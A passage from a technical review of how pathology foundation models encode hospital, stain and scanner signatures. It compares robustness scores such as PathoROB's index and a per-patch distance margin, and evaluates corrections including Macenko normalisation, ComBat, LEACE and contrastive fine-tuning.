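SO patches share only the grade and OS patches share only the hospital. If SO patches are generally closer than OS patches, grade affects the distances more than the hospital does. SS and OO patches don't show which matters more, since an SS patch may be close because of its grade, its stain or both, and an OO patch shares neither.

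The auditor should leave out patches from the same slide because they are often near-duplicates. The comparison also requires slides of every grade from every hospital, preferably in equal numbers.

### Two scores with the same name

The robustness index began as a ratio, which de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, calculated from the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. They added up the neighbours of each type over all patches:

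ratio = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

The ratio divides the number of neighbours with the same biology by the number from the same site. A value above 1 means more neighbours match on biology than on site.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues later built PathoROB, a public benchmark that they described in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its robustness index ignores the SS neighbours and is a share between 0 and 1:

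share = SO / (SO + OS)

The two versions can give very different results for the same neighbours. If a patch's 50 nearest neighbours are 40 SS, 2 SO, 6 OS and 2 OO, the ratio is 42/46, or 0.91, which looks nearly balanced, but the share is 2/8, or 0.25, which indicates that the site clearly has the stronger influence. With 10 SS, 8 SO, 24 OS and 8 OO neighbours, the share is still 0.25 but the ratio falls to 0.53. The ratio changes because SS neighbours pull it towards 1, although they carry no information about which influence is stronger.

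Readers therefore have to check which version a paper uses. De Jong and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.84 for a model called Phikon, which means the site dominates. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, reported a share of 0.84 for GenBio-PathFM on one PathoROB dataset, which means biology dominates.

A share of 0.5 isn't always neutral either. One PathoROB dataset has six classes of oesophageal tissue from three sources, with 500 patches for each class from each source. Each patch has 1,000 possible SO neighbours and 2,500 possible OS neighbours, so a random arrangement would score about 0.29. An auditor should calculate this baseline for any dataset where the number of classes differs from the number of sites.

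### Neighbours and errors in TCGA

De Jong and colleagues compared ten public pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches. They sampled from the 20 available combinations of five cancer types and five TCGA source sites, taking ten slides from each combination and ten patches from each slide. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

The group also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among its closest neighbours. They restricted this test to breast and colon cancer, which all five sites had supplied. If the site had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that led to a wrong label would come from the same site as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. Most errors therefore involved a patch of the other cancer from the same site.

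Logistic regression identified the site with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the foundation model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The models that were best for cancer type were also among the best for site, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether they predicted cancer type from features of the site. The site alone can't explain their accuracy, because with 20 equally common combinations of site and cancer type, a classifier given only the site would be right 25% of the time, no better than one that always predicted breast cancer. These models are more likely good at both tasks because they encode fine detail of every kind. Two of them, Phikon and Phikon-v2, were also pretrained partly on TCGA slides.

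### PathoROB's measurements

PathoROB extends the comparison to 20 models. The benchmark contains about 100,000 patches covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutions behind it. Of its four datasets, two come from TCGA, one is the oesophageal set, and the fourth, Camelyon, contains lymph node tissue with and without breast cancer from two Dutch hospitals.

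Classifiers recovered the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy, and none of the models was fully robust. In a two-dimensional map of Camelyon patches, Phikon-v2's embeddings grouped mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's grouped mainly by whether the tissue was tumour or normal. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Corrections that left the foundation model unchanged reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

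The share varies much more between models on Camelyon than on TCGA. In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) report Camelyon scores of 0.94 for their own new model, 0.80 for Virchow2, 0.54 for UNI2-h and 0.02 for Phikon-v2. On TCGA, the nine models they scored ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Several of Atlas 2's developers also developed PathoROB, so the model's lead needs independent confirmation. Grisi and colleagues obtained similar Camelyon scores for the older public models: 0.81 for Virchow2, 0.52 for UNI2-h and 0.02 for Phikon-v2.

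### Patches that the index leaves out

Grisi and colleagues mainly criticise PathoROB's index for silently omitting patches. A patch contributes only if at least one SO or OS patch is among its nearest neighbours. On Camelyon, between 10% and 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model, so two models' scores can be based on largely different patches.

The cause is the size of the neighbourhood. PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that best predicts biology for each model, then uses the median for all models, which was 11 on Camelyon. SS patches are the best predictors of biology because they resemble the patch in every way, and they filled 86% to 93% of the chosen neighbourhoods. The first SO or OS patch typically appeared at about rank 149 of 20,400. On the four-cancer TCGA dataset, where the neighbourhood was 71, at least 99% of patches contributed for every model.

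Counting neighbours also ignores how far away they are. When Grisi and colleagues gave closer neighbours more weight, the scores on Camelyon changed by at most 0.07 and the models' ranking barely changed, so the omitted patches are the more serious problem. The index is also a single total, so it can't show whether a model that does well overall fails badly on some patches.

### A margin for every patch

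Grisi and colleagues' alternative doesn't limit the search to a fixed neighbourhood. For each patch, they find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, however far away they are, and average the cosine distances in each group. The margin is

margin = (*d*_OS - *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

If the OS patches are at an average distance of 0.30 and the SO patches at 0.20, the margin is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. Swapping the distances gives -0.2. A positive margin means that patches with the same biology from another site are closer than patches with other biology from the same site. Doubling every distance leaves the margin unchanged, so a model can't raise it just by scaling up its embeddings.

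If we ignore noise and use ordinary distance instead of cosine distance in the two-coordinate example, an SO slide is 2*b* away and an OS slide is 2*a* away. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the margin is (2 - 6)/(2 + 6), or -0.5. It would be positive if the model encoded grade more strongly than site. The calculation does not use the correlation *r* between grade and site.

The group tested 20 pathology models and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from the pathology models' embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, where guessing between the two hospitals would give 0.50. Median margins ranged from -0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 were positive. The table shows ten of the pathology models and DINOv2-B.

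| Model | Balanced accuracy for site | PathoROB share | Patches contributing to the share | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.954 | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.927 | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.977 | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35.4% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.978 | 0.66 | 17% | 0.08 | 21.9% |
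| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.52 | 13% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.990 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.11 | 10% | -0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 17% | -0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.01 | 12% | -0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.912 | 0.56 | 68% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The last column shows the proportion of patches for which biology did not dominate. Grisi and colleagues give its range as 12.9% to 99.3% in their text, but report 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM in their results. Hibou-L's median of -0.44 means that for a typical patch, the nearest SO patches were about 2.6 times as far away as the nearest OS patches.

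Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches without a positive margin. Its worst tenth of patches averaged -0.20, compared with -0.11 for Virchow2. The worst tenth had a negative average for every model on all three PathoROB datasets in the group's main comparison. In an audit, the margin could be most useful for tracing these patches to a particular tissue or hospital, but the group has not yet demonstrated this.

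DINOv2-B had a higher margin than more than half of the pathology models on Camelyon, although nobody had trained it on tissue. Training on slides can evidently strengthen the site signature, as the earlier comparison between DenseNet121 and KimiaNet also suggested. But a high margin does not make a model useful, since DINOv2-B was the worst of all 21 models at distinguishing the four cancer types in the TCGA dataset.

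### Whole slides and finer labels

PathoROB's biological classes are mostly broad, such as tumour and normal tissue. Grisi and colleagues also used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals to test four models that produce one embedding for each whole slide. The hospital could be decoded almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings. When the biological label was cancer or no cancer, only PRISM had a positive median margin, at 0.26.

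They then used six grades, from benign to the most aggressive cancer, with 3,000 biopsies. All four medians were negative, from -0.47 to -0.09. The second test had different biopsies and a different design, so the finer label may not be the only reason for this result. But a smaller difference in tissue should change the embedding less, while the difference between hospitals stays the same. An auditor interested in grade should calculate the margin for grade rather than rely on a published score for tumour.

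### Training probes on increasingly biased data

A score based on distances is useful to an auditor only if it predicts how a trained probe will behave. PathoROB includes an experiment that can test this, and Grisi and colleagues repeated it. They trained logistic regression probes to predict biology, strengthening the correlation between biology and site in the training data from none to complete, then tested every probe on balanced data.

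They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. With two equally common classes and two equally large hospitals, it has the same size as the correlation *r* in the two-coordinate example. If each hospital supplies 100 patches, the training sets look like this:

| Cramér's V | Hospital A: tumour / normal | Hospital B: tumour / normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.6 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
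| 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

The number of patches in each class and from each hospital stays the same, so a fall in accuracy can't result from less training data. When V is 1, the labels are equally compatible with a probe for tumour and a probe for the hospital, so what the probe learns depends on which signal is easier to find in the embedding.

PathoROB summarises the damage as the average percentage drop in accuracy from its value at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues object that this treats very different failures alike. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 are both losses of about 17%, but with two classes, the first probe has lost all its accuracy above chance and the second only 35%. They express each loss as a fraction of the starting accuracy above chance, then average over the whole range of V.

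The margin predicted the order of the losses well. The group measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Dataset | Margin, known sites | Margin, new sites | PathoROB share, known sites | PathoROB share, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| TCGA, four cancers | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
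| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The correlations are lower at new sites than at known sites, which supplied the probe's training data, partly because accuracy at new sites also depends on how well the probe works on an unfamiliar stain. The PathoROB share predicts the losses about as well as the margin does, and better for new sites in the oesophageal data. The margin is therefore little improvement for choosing between models, even though the PathoROB share leaves out some patches.

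These correlations probably overstate how well either score would work in a new project. For Camelyon and TCGA, the scores were calculated on the same patches used in the known-site experiment. The 20 models also include close relatives, such as UNI and UNI2-h, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy a particular probe will lose.

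### Does it matter if the site is decodable but unused?

A decodable site is arguably harmless as long as the final classifier ignores it. The two-coordinate example partly supports this, because the best probe gives the site no weight when grade and hospital are uncorrelated.

De Jong and colleagues reply that the directions for site and biology are unlikely to be perpendicular, because hospitals treat different patients, so removing the site later may also remove biology. They also found that when the site often led the nearest-neighbour classifier to misclassify a patch, logistic regression was more likely to misclassify it too. This suggests that a trained classifier doesn't simply ignore the site. But some patches contain too little tissue to identify the cancer, and both classifiers would be more likely to misclassify those whether or not they used the site.

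Grisi and colleagues' results provide stronger evidence. Across the 20 models tested on Camelyon, the more accurately the nearest-neighbour classifier identified the site, the lower the median margin tended to be (rank correlation -0.94). The margin in turn predicted how much a probe's performance dropped when it was trained on biased data. When the site was a useful shortcut, probes therefore generally lost more performance on models whose embeddings made the site easier to identify.

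That correlation comes partly from the method and the dataset. The classifier and the margin both depend on which patches are close together, so they are not independent measurements. On Camelyon, the same type of classifier distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93 for every pathology model, so the models differed mainly in how strongly they encoded the site. The group's published results imply weaker correlations of about -0.75 for the four TCGA cancers and -0.86 for the oesophageal data.

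On TCGA, the models differed more in how well they encoded biology than in how strongly they encoded the site. The site was harder to decode from MUSK than from most models, but so was the cancer type, and MUSK ranked only twelfth by margin. The site was fairly easy to decode from GenBio-PathFM, but that model ranked second, probably because it encoded cancer type well. The strength of the site signal relative to the biology matters more than whether the site can be decoded.

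A linear probe can miss this difference. In de Jong and colleagues' data, logistic regression identified the site with 95.7% accuracy from a shortened form of Virchow2's embedding and 95.6% from UNI's, although the ratios for the two models were 1.2 and 0.88. A linear probe can find the site even in a direction that has little effect on distances, so high accuracy for the site is a reason to calculate the margin also.

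Encoding the site does little harm unless the training labels are also linked to the site. A probe trained on UNI embeddings of balanced data could be safer than one trained on Virchow2 embeddings of badly unbalanced data.

### Choosing between models

Kong, Radovich and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, note that the leading pathology models now differ little on standard tasks, yet developers seldom compare them on robustness. Published robustness scores can help in choosing a model, but they conflict when they measure different things.

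In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered images artificially instead of comparing hospitals. They trained linear probes on twelve pathology models, then applied eleven kinds of change, including noise, compression, blur and altered stain. For each kind, a program searched for the version that did the most damage within a set limit. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the four best models, although it ranked near the bottom by margin on Camelyon.

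Both results can be correct. Yajnik and colleagues did not deliberately link the labels to the site, so information about the site was less useful to their probes. Artificial changes may also differ from those between real laboratories. Their test is relevant to whether a finished classifier will still work on a poor scan, while the margin is more relevant to whether a concept probe will learn to detect the hospital.

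A model's size is a poor guide to its robustness. Yajnik and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best on PathoROB, along with models that learned from images and text together. But when models were ranked by margin on Camelyon, CONCH and H0-mini, with 86 million parameters each, were in the top five, while Prov-GigaPath, with 1.1 billion, was thirteenth. MUSK was eleventh, although it learned from both images and text.

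Models' rankings also depend partly on the dataset. Grisi and colleagues found similar rankings on their three main datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but Midnight-12k was seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. Its training slides all came from TCGA, which supplied one of those two datasets. To test whether this explained its success, the group compared TCGA patches with others in a larger oesophageal collection. Midnight-12k gained more from the TCGA patches than any other model but still led without them, so familiarity with TCGA slides had increased its lead but didn't fully explain it.

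Developers have also started to improve their models' scores directly. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports raising the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. As more developers do this, a high score on PathoROB's public datasets may become weaker evidence that a model is robust on data from an auditor's own hospitals.

### Confounders without a label

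The robustness index and the margin both require labels for biology and site. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo (2025) propose a score that needs only site labels. They average the patch embeddings of each slide, reduce the averages to a two-dimensional map and measure how tightly slides from the same hospital cluster. A score near 0 means slides from different hospitals overlap, and a score near 1 means they form separate clusters.

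Across eight models and 621 skin tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals, scores ranged from 0.03 for KEEP to 0.69 for PLIP. The scores correlated with de Jong and colleagues' ratio (absolute correlation 0.89). The method is convenient when biological labels are missing, but it can't distinguish the effect of a hospital's stain from that of its patient mix. For example, dermatofibromas made up 38% of the slides from Valencia and 26% of those from Granada, so even a model that encoded only tumour type would separate the hospitals slightly. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions can also distort the distances between them.

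All of these scores miss unlabelled confounders, such as a change of scanner within one hospital. A low margin also doesn't show which step of a hospital's processing to correct.

An unlabelled confounder can even improve a model's score. Suppose two hospitals both scan biopsies on one type of scanner and surgical specimens on another, and most high-grade tumours are surgical specimens. High-grade patches from the two hospitals then tend to share a scanner type as well as a grade. This brings the SO patches closer and raises the margin, so the scanner's influence is counted as biology. If the scanner type was recorded, an auditor can repeat the calculation with it in place of the hospital. Grisi and colleagues' formula allows this, but they tested it only with hospitals, not with several confounders at once or with continuous ones such as the delay before fixation.

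## Correcting for stain and scanner, and testing on the same tissue processed twice

Researchers have tried to remove the site signature from images, embeddings and foundation models. Many of these corrections compare slides from different hospitals, so they can treat a difference between patients as a difference in stain. Paired slides avoid this problem because they show the same tissue stained or scanned in more than one way.

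### Matching the colours of two slides

Reinhard normalisation adapts a 2001 method for transferring colours between photographs. Software converts a slide from red, green and blue to a system with one channel for brightness and two for colour. It then shifts and stretches each channel to match a reference slide:

new value = (old value - slide average) × (reference SD / slide SD) + reference average

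If a slide's brightness averages 60 with a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and the reference averages 70 with an SD of 15, a pixel's brightness changes from 65 to 77.5.

The method does not account for what the tissue contains. A slide packed with tumour cells is bluer than one of connective tissue because it has more nuclei. Matching it to a pinker reference adds pink even if both slides were stained identically.

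Macenko normalisation reduces this problem by estimating the two stains separately. Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stain SAN*, set out the mathematics. The first step converts each colour channel to optical density:

optical density = -log(*I* / *I*₀)

Here *I* is the pixel's brightness and *I*₀ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255. Optical density is convenient because it rises in proportion to the amount of stain. A layer that lets a quarter of the light through has an optical density of 1.39, and two such layers, which let a sixteenth through, have 2.77.

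The second step splits the slide into colours and amounts:

*V* = *W*·*H*

*V* contains the pixels' optical densities. *W* contains two stain vectors, the colours of pure haematoxylin and pure eosin, and *H* gives the amount of each stain in each pixel. To find *W*, the software discards nearly clear pixels and fits a plane to the rest, since mixtures of two stains lie roughly on a plane. Pixels near one edge of the spread are almost pure haematoxylin, and those near the other almost pure eosin. The software then replaces *W* with the stain vectors of a reference slide, usually rescales *H* so that its highest values match the reference, and converts the result back to an ordinary image.

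A slide with many nuclei therefore keeps its many blue pixels. But the rescaling can remove biological signal, because it lightens nuclei that are dark from disease as well as those that are dark from long staining.

Both methods calculate a pixel's new colour from its old colour and a few constants for the whole slide. They do not use the neighbouring pixels, so they cannot sharpen a blurred nucleus, remove the blocks left by JPEG compression or change how many pixels a nucleus covers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that normalisation does not address differences in resolution, compression or image-processing software. These remaining differences help explain why Howard and colleagues' networks still recognised the hospital after normalisation.

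Normalisation can nevertheless reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) trained classifiers on lymph node slides while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis. Macenko normalisation protected them better than Reinhard normalisation did. When the link was complete, several foundation models had an AUROC near zero after Reinhard normalisation. Scores that low probably mean that the test slides reversed the link the classifiers had learned.

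### Varying the colours during training

Colour augmentation makes a classifier less sensitive to stain by training it on many versions of each image. In the form that Kim and colleagues describe, software separates the stains and changes the amount of each at random:

new amount = *α* × old amount + *β*

It draws *α* from a narrow range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and *β* from another small range. The same tumour may therefore have 15% more haematoxylin in one copy and 8% less in the next, while its label stays the same.

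Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation outperformed normalisation on several classification tasks, but they point out that random colour changes may not cover the colours of a new laboratory. Their method randomly recolours training images around a typical stain and converts test images to that stain. It raised the AUROC for oestrogen receptor status by 11.4% in one comparison between two breast cancer collections.

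An auditor who cannot retrain the foundation model can still embed several recoloured copies of each slide and train the probe on all of them. In the two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose recolouring adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the site coordinate. The least-squares probe then gives that coordinate a relative weight of 0.18 instead of 0.57, and its accuracy on unaltered slides with balanced sites rises from 63% to 80%. If the site coordinate reflects sharpness instead of colour, recolouring does not change it, so accuracy stays at 63%.

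### ComBat on colon and stomach cancers

Stain normalisation requires the original images, whereas batch correction adjusts the embeddings. ComBat, which comes from gene-expression research, assumes that each site shifts and stretches every number in the embedding. For one such number, *Y*, the model is

*Y* = *α* + *γ* + *δ*·*ε*

The average across all sites is *α*, the site's shift is *γ*, its stretch is *δ*, and *ε* is the remaining variation. ComBat reverses the shift and the stretch:

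corrected *Y* = (*Y* - *α* - *γ*) / *δ* + *α*

If the overall average is 5 and a site has a shift of 2 and a stretch of 1.5, ComBat corrects a value of 10 to 7. Estimates of shift and stretch are unreliable for a site with few slides, so ComBat pulls each site's estimates towards values typical of that site's whole embedding.

Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, tested this on TCGA slides from 434 patients with colon cancer and 373 with stomach cancer. They computed embeddings with three networks. One ResNet50 had learned from everyday photographs, while CCL-ResNet50 and CTransPath had learned from pathology slides. The group then trained classifiers to predict the site:

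| Cancer | Network | AUROC for site, no correction | After Macenko | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | ResNet50 (photographs) | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.887 |
| Colon | CCL-ResNet50 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.506 |
| Colon | CTransPath | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.580 |
| Stomach | ResNet50 (photographs) | 0.978 | 0.954 | 0.591 |
| Stomach | CCL-ResNet50 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.528 |
| Stomach | CTransPath | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.534 |

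Macenko normalisation made almost no difference. ComBat reduced the score to roughly chance in five of the six cases, although the 0.580 for CTransPath is an average of folds that ranged from 0.435 to 0.803. The exception was the photograph-trained network on colon cancer. ComBat adjusts each number separately, and the group suggests that this network encodes the site partly in combinations of numbers. Correcting only the shift worked about as well as correcting both shift and stretch.

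Murchan and colleagues then predicted properties of the patients and tumours. With CTransPath embeddings of colon cancer, the AUROC for race fell from 0.835 to 0.471. It also fell from 0.642 to 0.538 for *RNF43* mutation and from 0.598 to 0.521 for *KRAS* mutation, but only the fall for race was statistically significant. The AUROC barely changed for microsatellite instability (0.667 before and 0.669 after) or *BRAF* mutation (0.728 before and 0.741 after).

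The group concludes that ComBat removes shortcuts and preserves true signals from the tissue. The evidence that it preserves true signals is weaker than it looks, because neither microsatellite instability nor *BRAF* was significantly associated with site in this collection, so making the sites alike could remove little of either signal. *TP53* mutation is a harder test because it did vary by site, and its AUROC barely changed (0.686 and 0.680).

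ComBat also did not clearly improve performance on 104 patients from another collection. With CCL-ResNet50 embeddings, the AUROC rose from 0.622 to 0.691 for *BRAF* but fell from 0.853 to 0.815 for microsatellite instability and from 0.603 to 0.522 for *KRAS*. The confidence intervals extend at least 0.11 on either side of these estimates, so all of the changes could be noise.

The group also mapped how far ComBat moved each patch's embedding. In slides from one supplier, the largest corrections were in areas with pen marks. In slides from a Brazilian hospital, the largest corrections included folds, debris and fat, while tumour changed less. But in slides from a Polish cancer centre, ComBat mainly corrected loose connective tissue in the stomach lining, which is patient tissue, not an obvious artefact.

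### When a correction removes the tumour

Suppose one number in the embedding averages 10 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital A's stain adds 2 to both. Hospital A supplied 90 tumour samples and 10 normal ones, and hospital B supplied the reverse. The average is 11 at A and 1 at B. Only 2 points of that difference come from the stain, but a correction that makes the averages equal removes all 10:

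| Tissue | Before correction | After subtracting the hospital's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 12 | 1 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 10 | 9 |
| Normal, hospital A | 2 | -9 |
| Normal, hospital B | 0 | -1 |

Most tumours come from A and most normal samples from B, so a typical tumour now has a value of 1 and a typical normal sample has a value of -1. ComBat's rescaling doesn't widen this gap, because the values vary equally at both hospitals. If each hospital had supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal samples, the hospital averages would have been 7 and 5, and the correction would have removed exactly the 2-point difference due to stain.

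An auditor can detect over-correction by comparing the AUROC within each hospital with the AUROC for all samples together. Suppose the values in the table vary with a standard deviation of 4. Within each hospital, the AUROC is 0.96 both before and after the correction, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. For all samples together, it falls from 0.98 to 0.70, whereas removing only the effect of the stain would have lowered it to 0.96. The correction has probably removed a shortcut if the combined AUROC falls to about the within-hospital level, and biological signal if it falls well below that.

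Another clue is that the correction reverses the difference between the hospitals. A's tumours score slightly higher than B's before the correction and much lower afterwards, because A's average included so many tumour samples. The auditor can also re-estimate the shift from a subset with equal numbers of tumour and normal samples from each hospital. Here the estimate would drop from 10 to 2, showing that the first estimate mostly reflected biology.

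ComBat can include a known label in its model, so that it compares tumours with tumours across hospitals. The hospital shifts must then be estimated from the training slides alone, as with confounder regression. Murchan and colleagues' version did not include a label.

### Erasing the direction that separates hospitals

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a label from embeddings by deleting the information that a linear classifier could use. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula for an embedding *E* and a label with two values, such as hospital A or B:

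*E*′ = *E* - *Σ*^(1/2) *P* *Σ*^(-1/2) (*E* - *μ*)

The formula first subtracts the average embedding, *μ*. Multiplying by *Σ*^(-1/2), where *Σ* is the covariance of the embeddings, gives all directions the same variance and removes their correlations. *P* keeps only the direction in which the two hospitals' averages differ. *Σ*^(1/2) restores the original scale, and the formula subtracts the result from the embedding. The two hospitals' embeddings then have the same average, so no linear predictor of the hospital can beat a constant guess. LEACE changes the embeddings less than any other linear edit that achieves this.

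Once fitted, LEACE can process a slide whose hospital is unknown. When the hospital is known, *LEACE* (2023) derives an even smaller edit, which is confounder regression with the overall average added back. This edit therefore has the same problem as confounder regression when hospitals have unequal numbers of tumours.

The general version has the same problem. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE leaves a single number, *h*₁ - 0.27·*h*₂. For high-grade slides, it averages 0.2 at hospital A and 1.8 at hospital B. For low-grade slides, it averages -1.8 at A and -0.2 at B. Each hospital's overall average is zero, so a linear probe cannot identify the hospital across the whole collection. But among high-grade slides, the number separates the hospitals with an AUROC of 0.86. With balanced sites, it predicts grade with 77% accuracy, compared with 84% for the grade coordinate alone.

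He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose two yes-or-no labels are correlated. If linear predictors cannot detect the first label in an embedding, either overall or among cases with the same value of the second, then the embedding has also lost all linear information about the second. The researchers demonstrate the problem on chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier for chest tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, a result that could be mistaken for successful erasure.

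Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference within each diagnosis separately. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost. In the two-coordinate example, it would delete only *h*₂ and restore the full 84%. Fitting it requires both labels, but applying it to new images requires neither. He and colleagues designed the method to protect patients' privacy and tested it on photographs and X-rays, so its value for auditing pathology probes is unproven.

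They also warn about the common check of fitting a linear probe for the site after LEACE. On the slides used to fit the eraser, the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever those slides contain. An auditor should therefore test for the site on new slides, with both linear and nonlinear classifiers, and separately within each grade.

### Combining corrections and retraining the model

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the corrections PathoROB's developers tested reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them, even when they combined stain normalisation with batch correction. Corrected embeddings therefore need the same tests as uncorrected ones.

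A more ambitious approach is to continue training the foundation model until its embeddings depend less on stain and scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the July 2026 study of ten models, reports that this made every model more robust. Phikon-v2's average PathoROB index rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and Prov-GigaPath's from 0.62 to 0.89, but Phikon reached only 0.63. All ten models also improved on average across 63 slide-level tasks, and nine improved at predicting gene activity.

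The study also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals and measured how well the clusters matched known labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. Afterwards it was 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although the training had not included any of those hospitals. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings from the three hospitals that shared a scanner model had formed a single cloud, so much of the hospital signature probably came from the scanner.

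The paper does not disclose its training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* provides an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Each training step uses tiles from 900 tissue locations, each imaged under the same two combinations of stain and scanner. Training pulls the embedding of a tile from the first combination towards that of the matching tile from the second and pushes it away from those of the other 899. All 900 tiles from the second combination share a stain and a scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match.

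SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. More convincingly, the average AUROC over 38 tasks from a separate collection also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

However, scores on one TCGA classification task fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* says the models may have lost either a shortcut or useful biology. The gains on the separate collection make a widespread loss of biology less likely, but they don't explain the drop on this task. Repeating the task with preserved-site cross-validation, which tests models on hospitals not used in training, would help. If the fine-tuned models then do at least as well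 as the originals, the lost points probably came from a shortcut.

### Datasets that process the same tissue more than once

The training images for SPECTRA came from PLISM, a public dataset built to separate the effects of processing from those of tissue. Each PLISM slide holds small samples of 46 human tissues, according to *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. The dataset's creators stained neighbouring sections under 13 conditions and scanned each on seven slide scanners, producing 91 whole-slide images. A later release aligns 16,278 locations across all 91 images, so an auditor can compare the same place under every combination of stain and scanner.

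When only the scanner changes, the two images show exactly the same cells, but changing the stain requires a neighbouring section, which has the same tissue structure but not quite the same cells. This probably helps explain why, before fine-tuning, the seven models in SPECTRA picked the matching tile from 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time when the scanner changed, but only 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed.

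PLISM may also exaggerate ordinary variation in stain. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* excludes two of PLISM's 13 staining conditions because overnight exposure to haematoxylin made the stain unrealistically intense. An auditor can report results with and without those two conditions.

Other datasets vary only the scanner but contain more patients. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices. They used 14 pretrained models to train classifiers for grade and receptor status on TCGA, then applied the classifiers to all 1,920 images. As in the earlier rescanning results, probabilities shifted while AUROC changed little, and none of the pretrained models was reliably robust. Two of the five devices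 were the same Hamamatsu model, which gives a baseline for how much scores vary when the scanner type stays the same.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices and measured how much predictions of *EGFR* mutation varied between scans of the same specimen. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by the size of their average, then averaged this coefficient of variation over 224 test specimens. They also tested ScanGen, a correction that trains a small network to bring together scans of the same specimen and move apart scans of different specimens from the same scanner.

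| Foundation model | AUROC for *EGFR* | Variation between scanners | AUROC with ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.121 |
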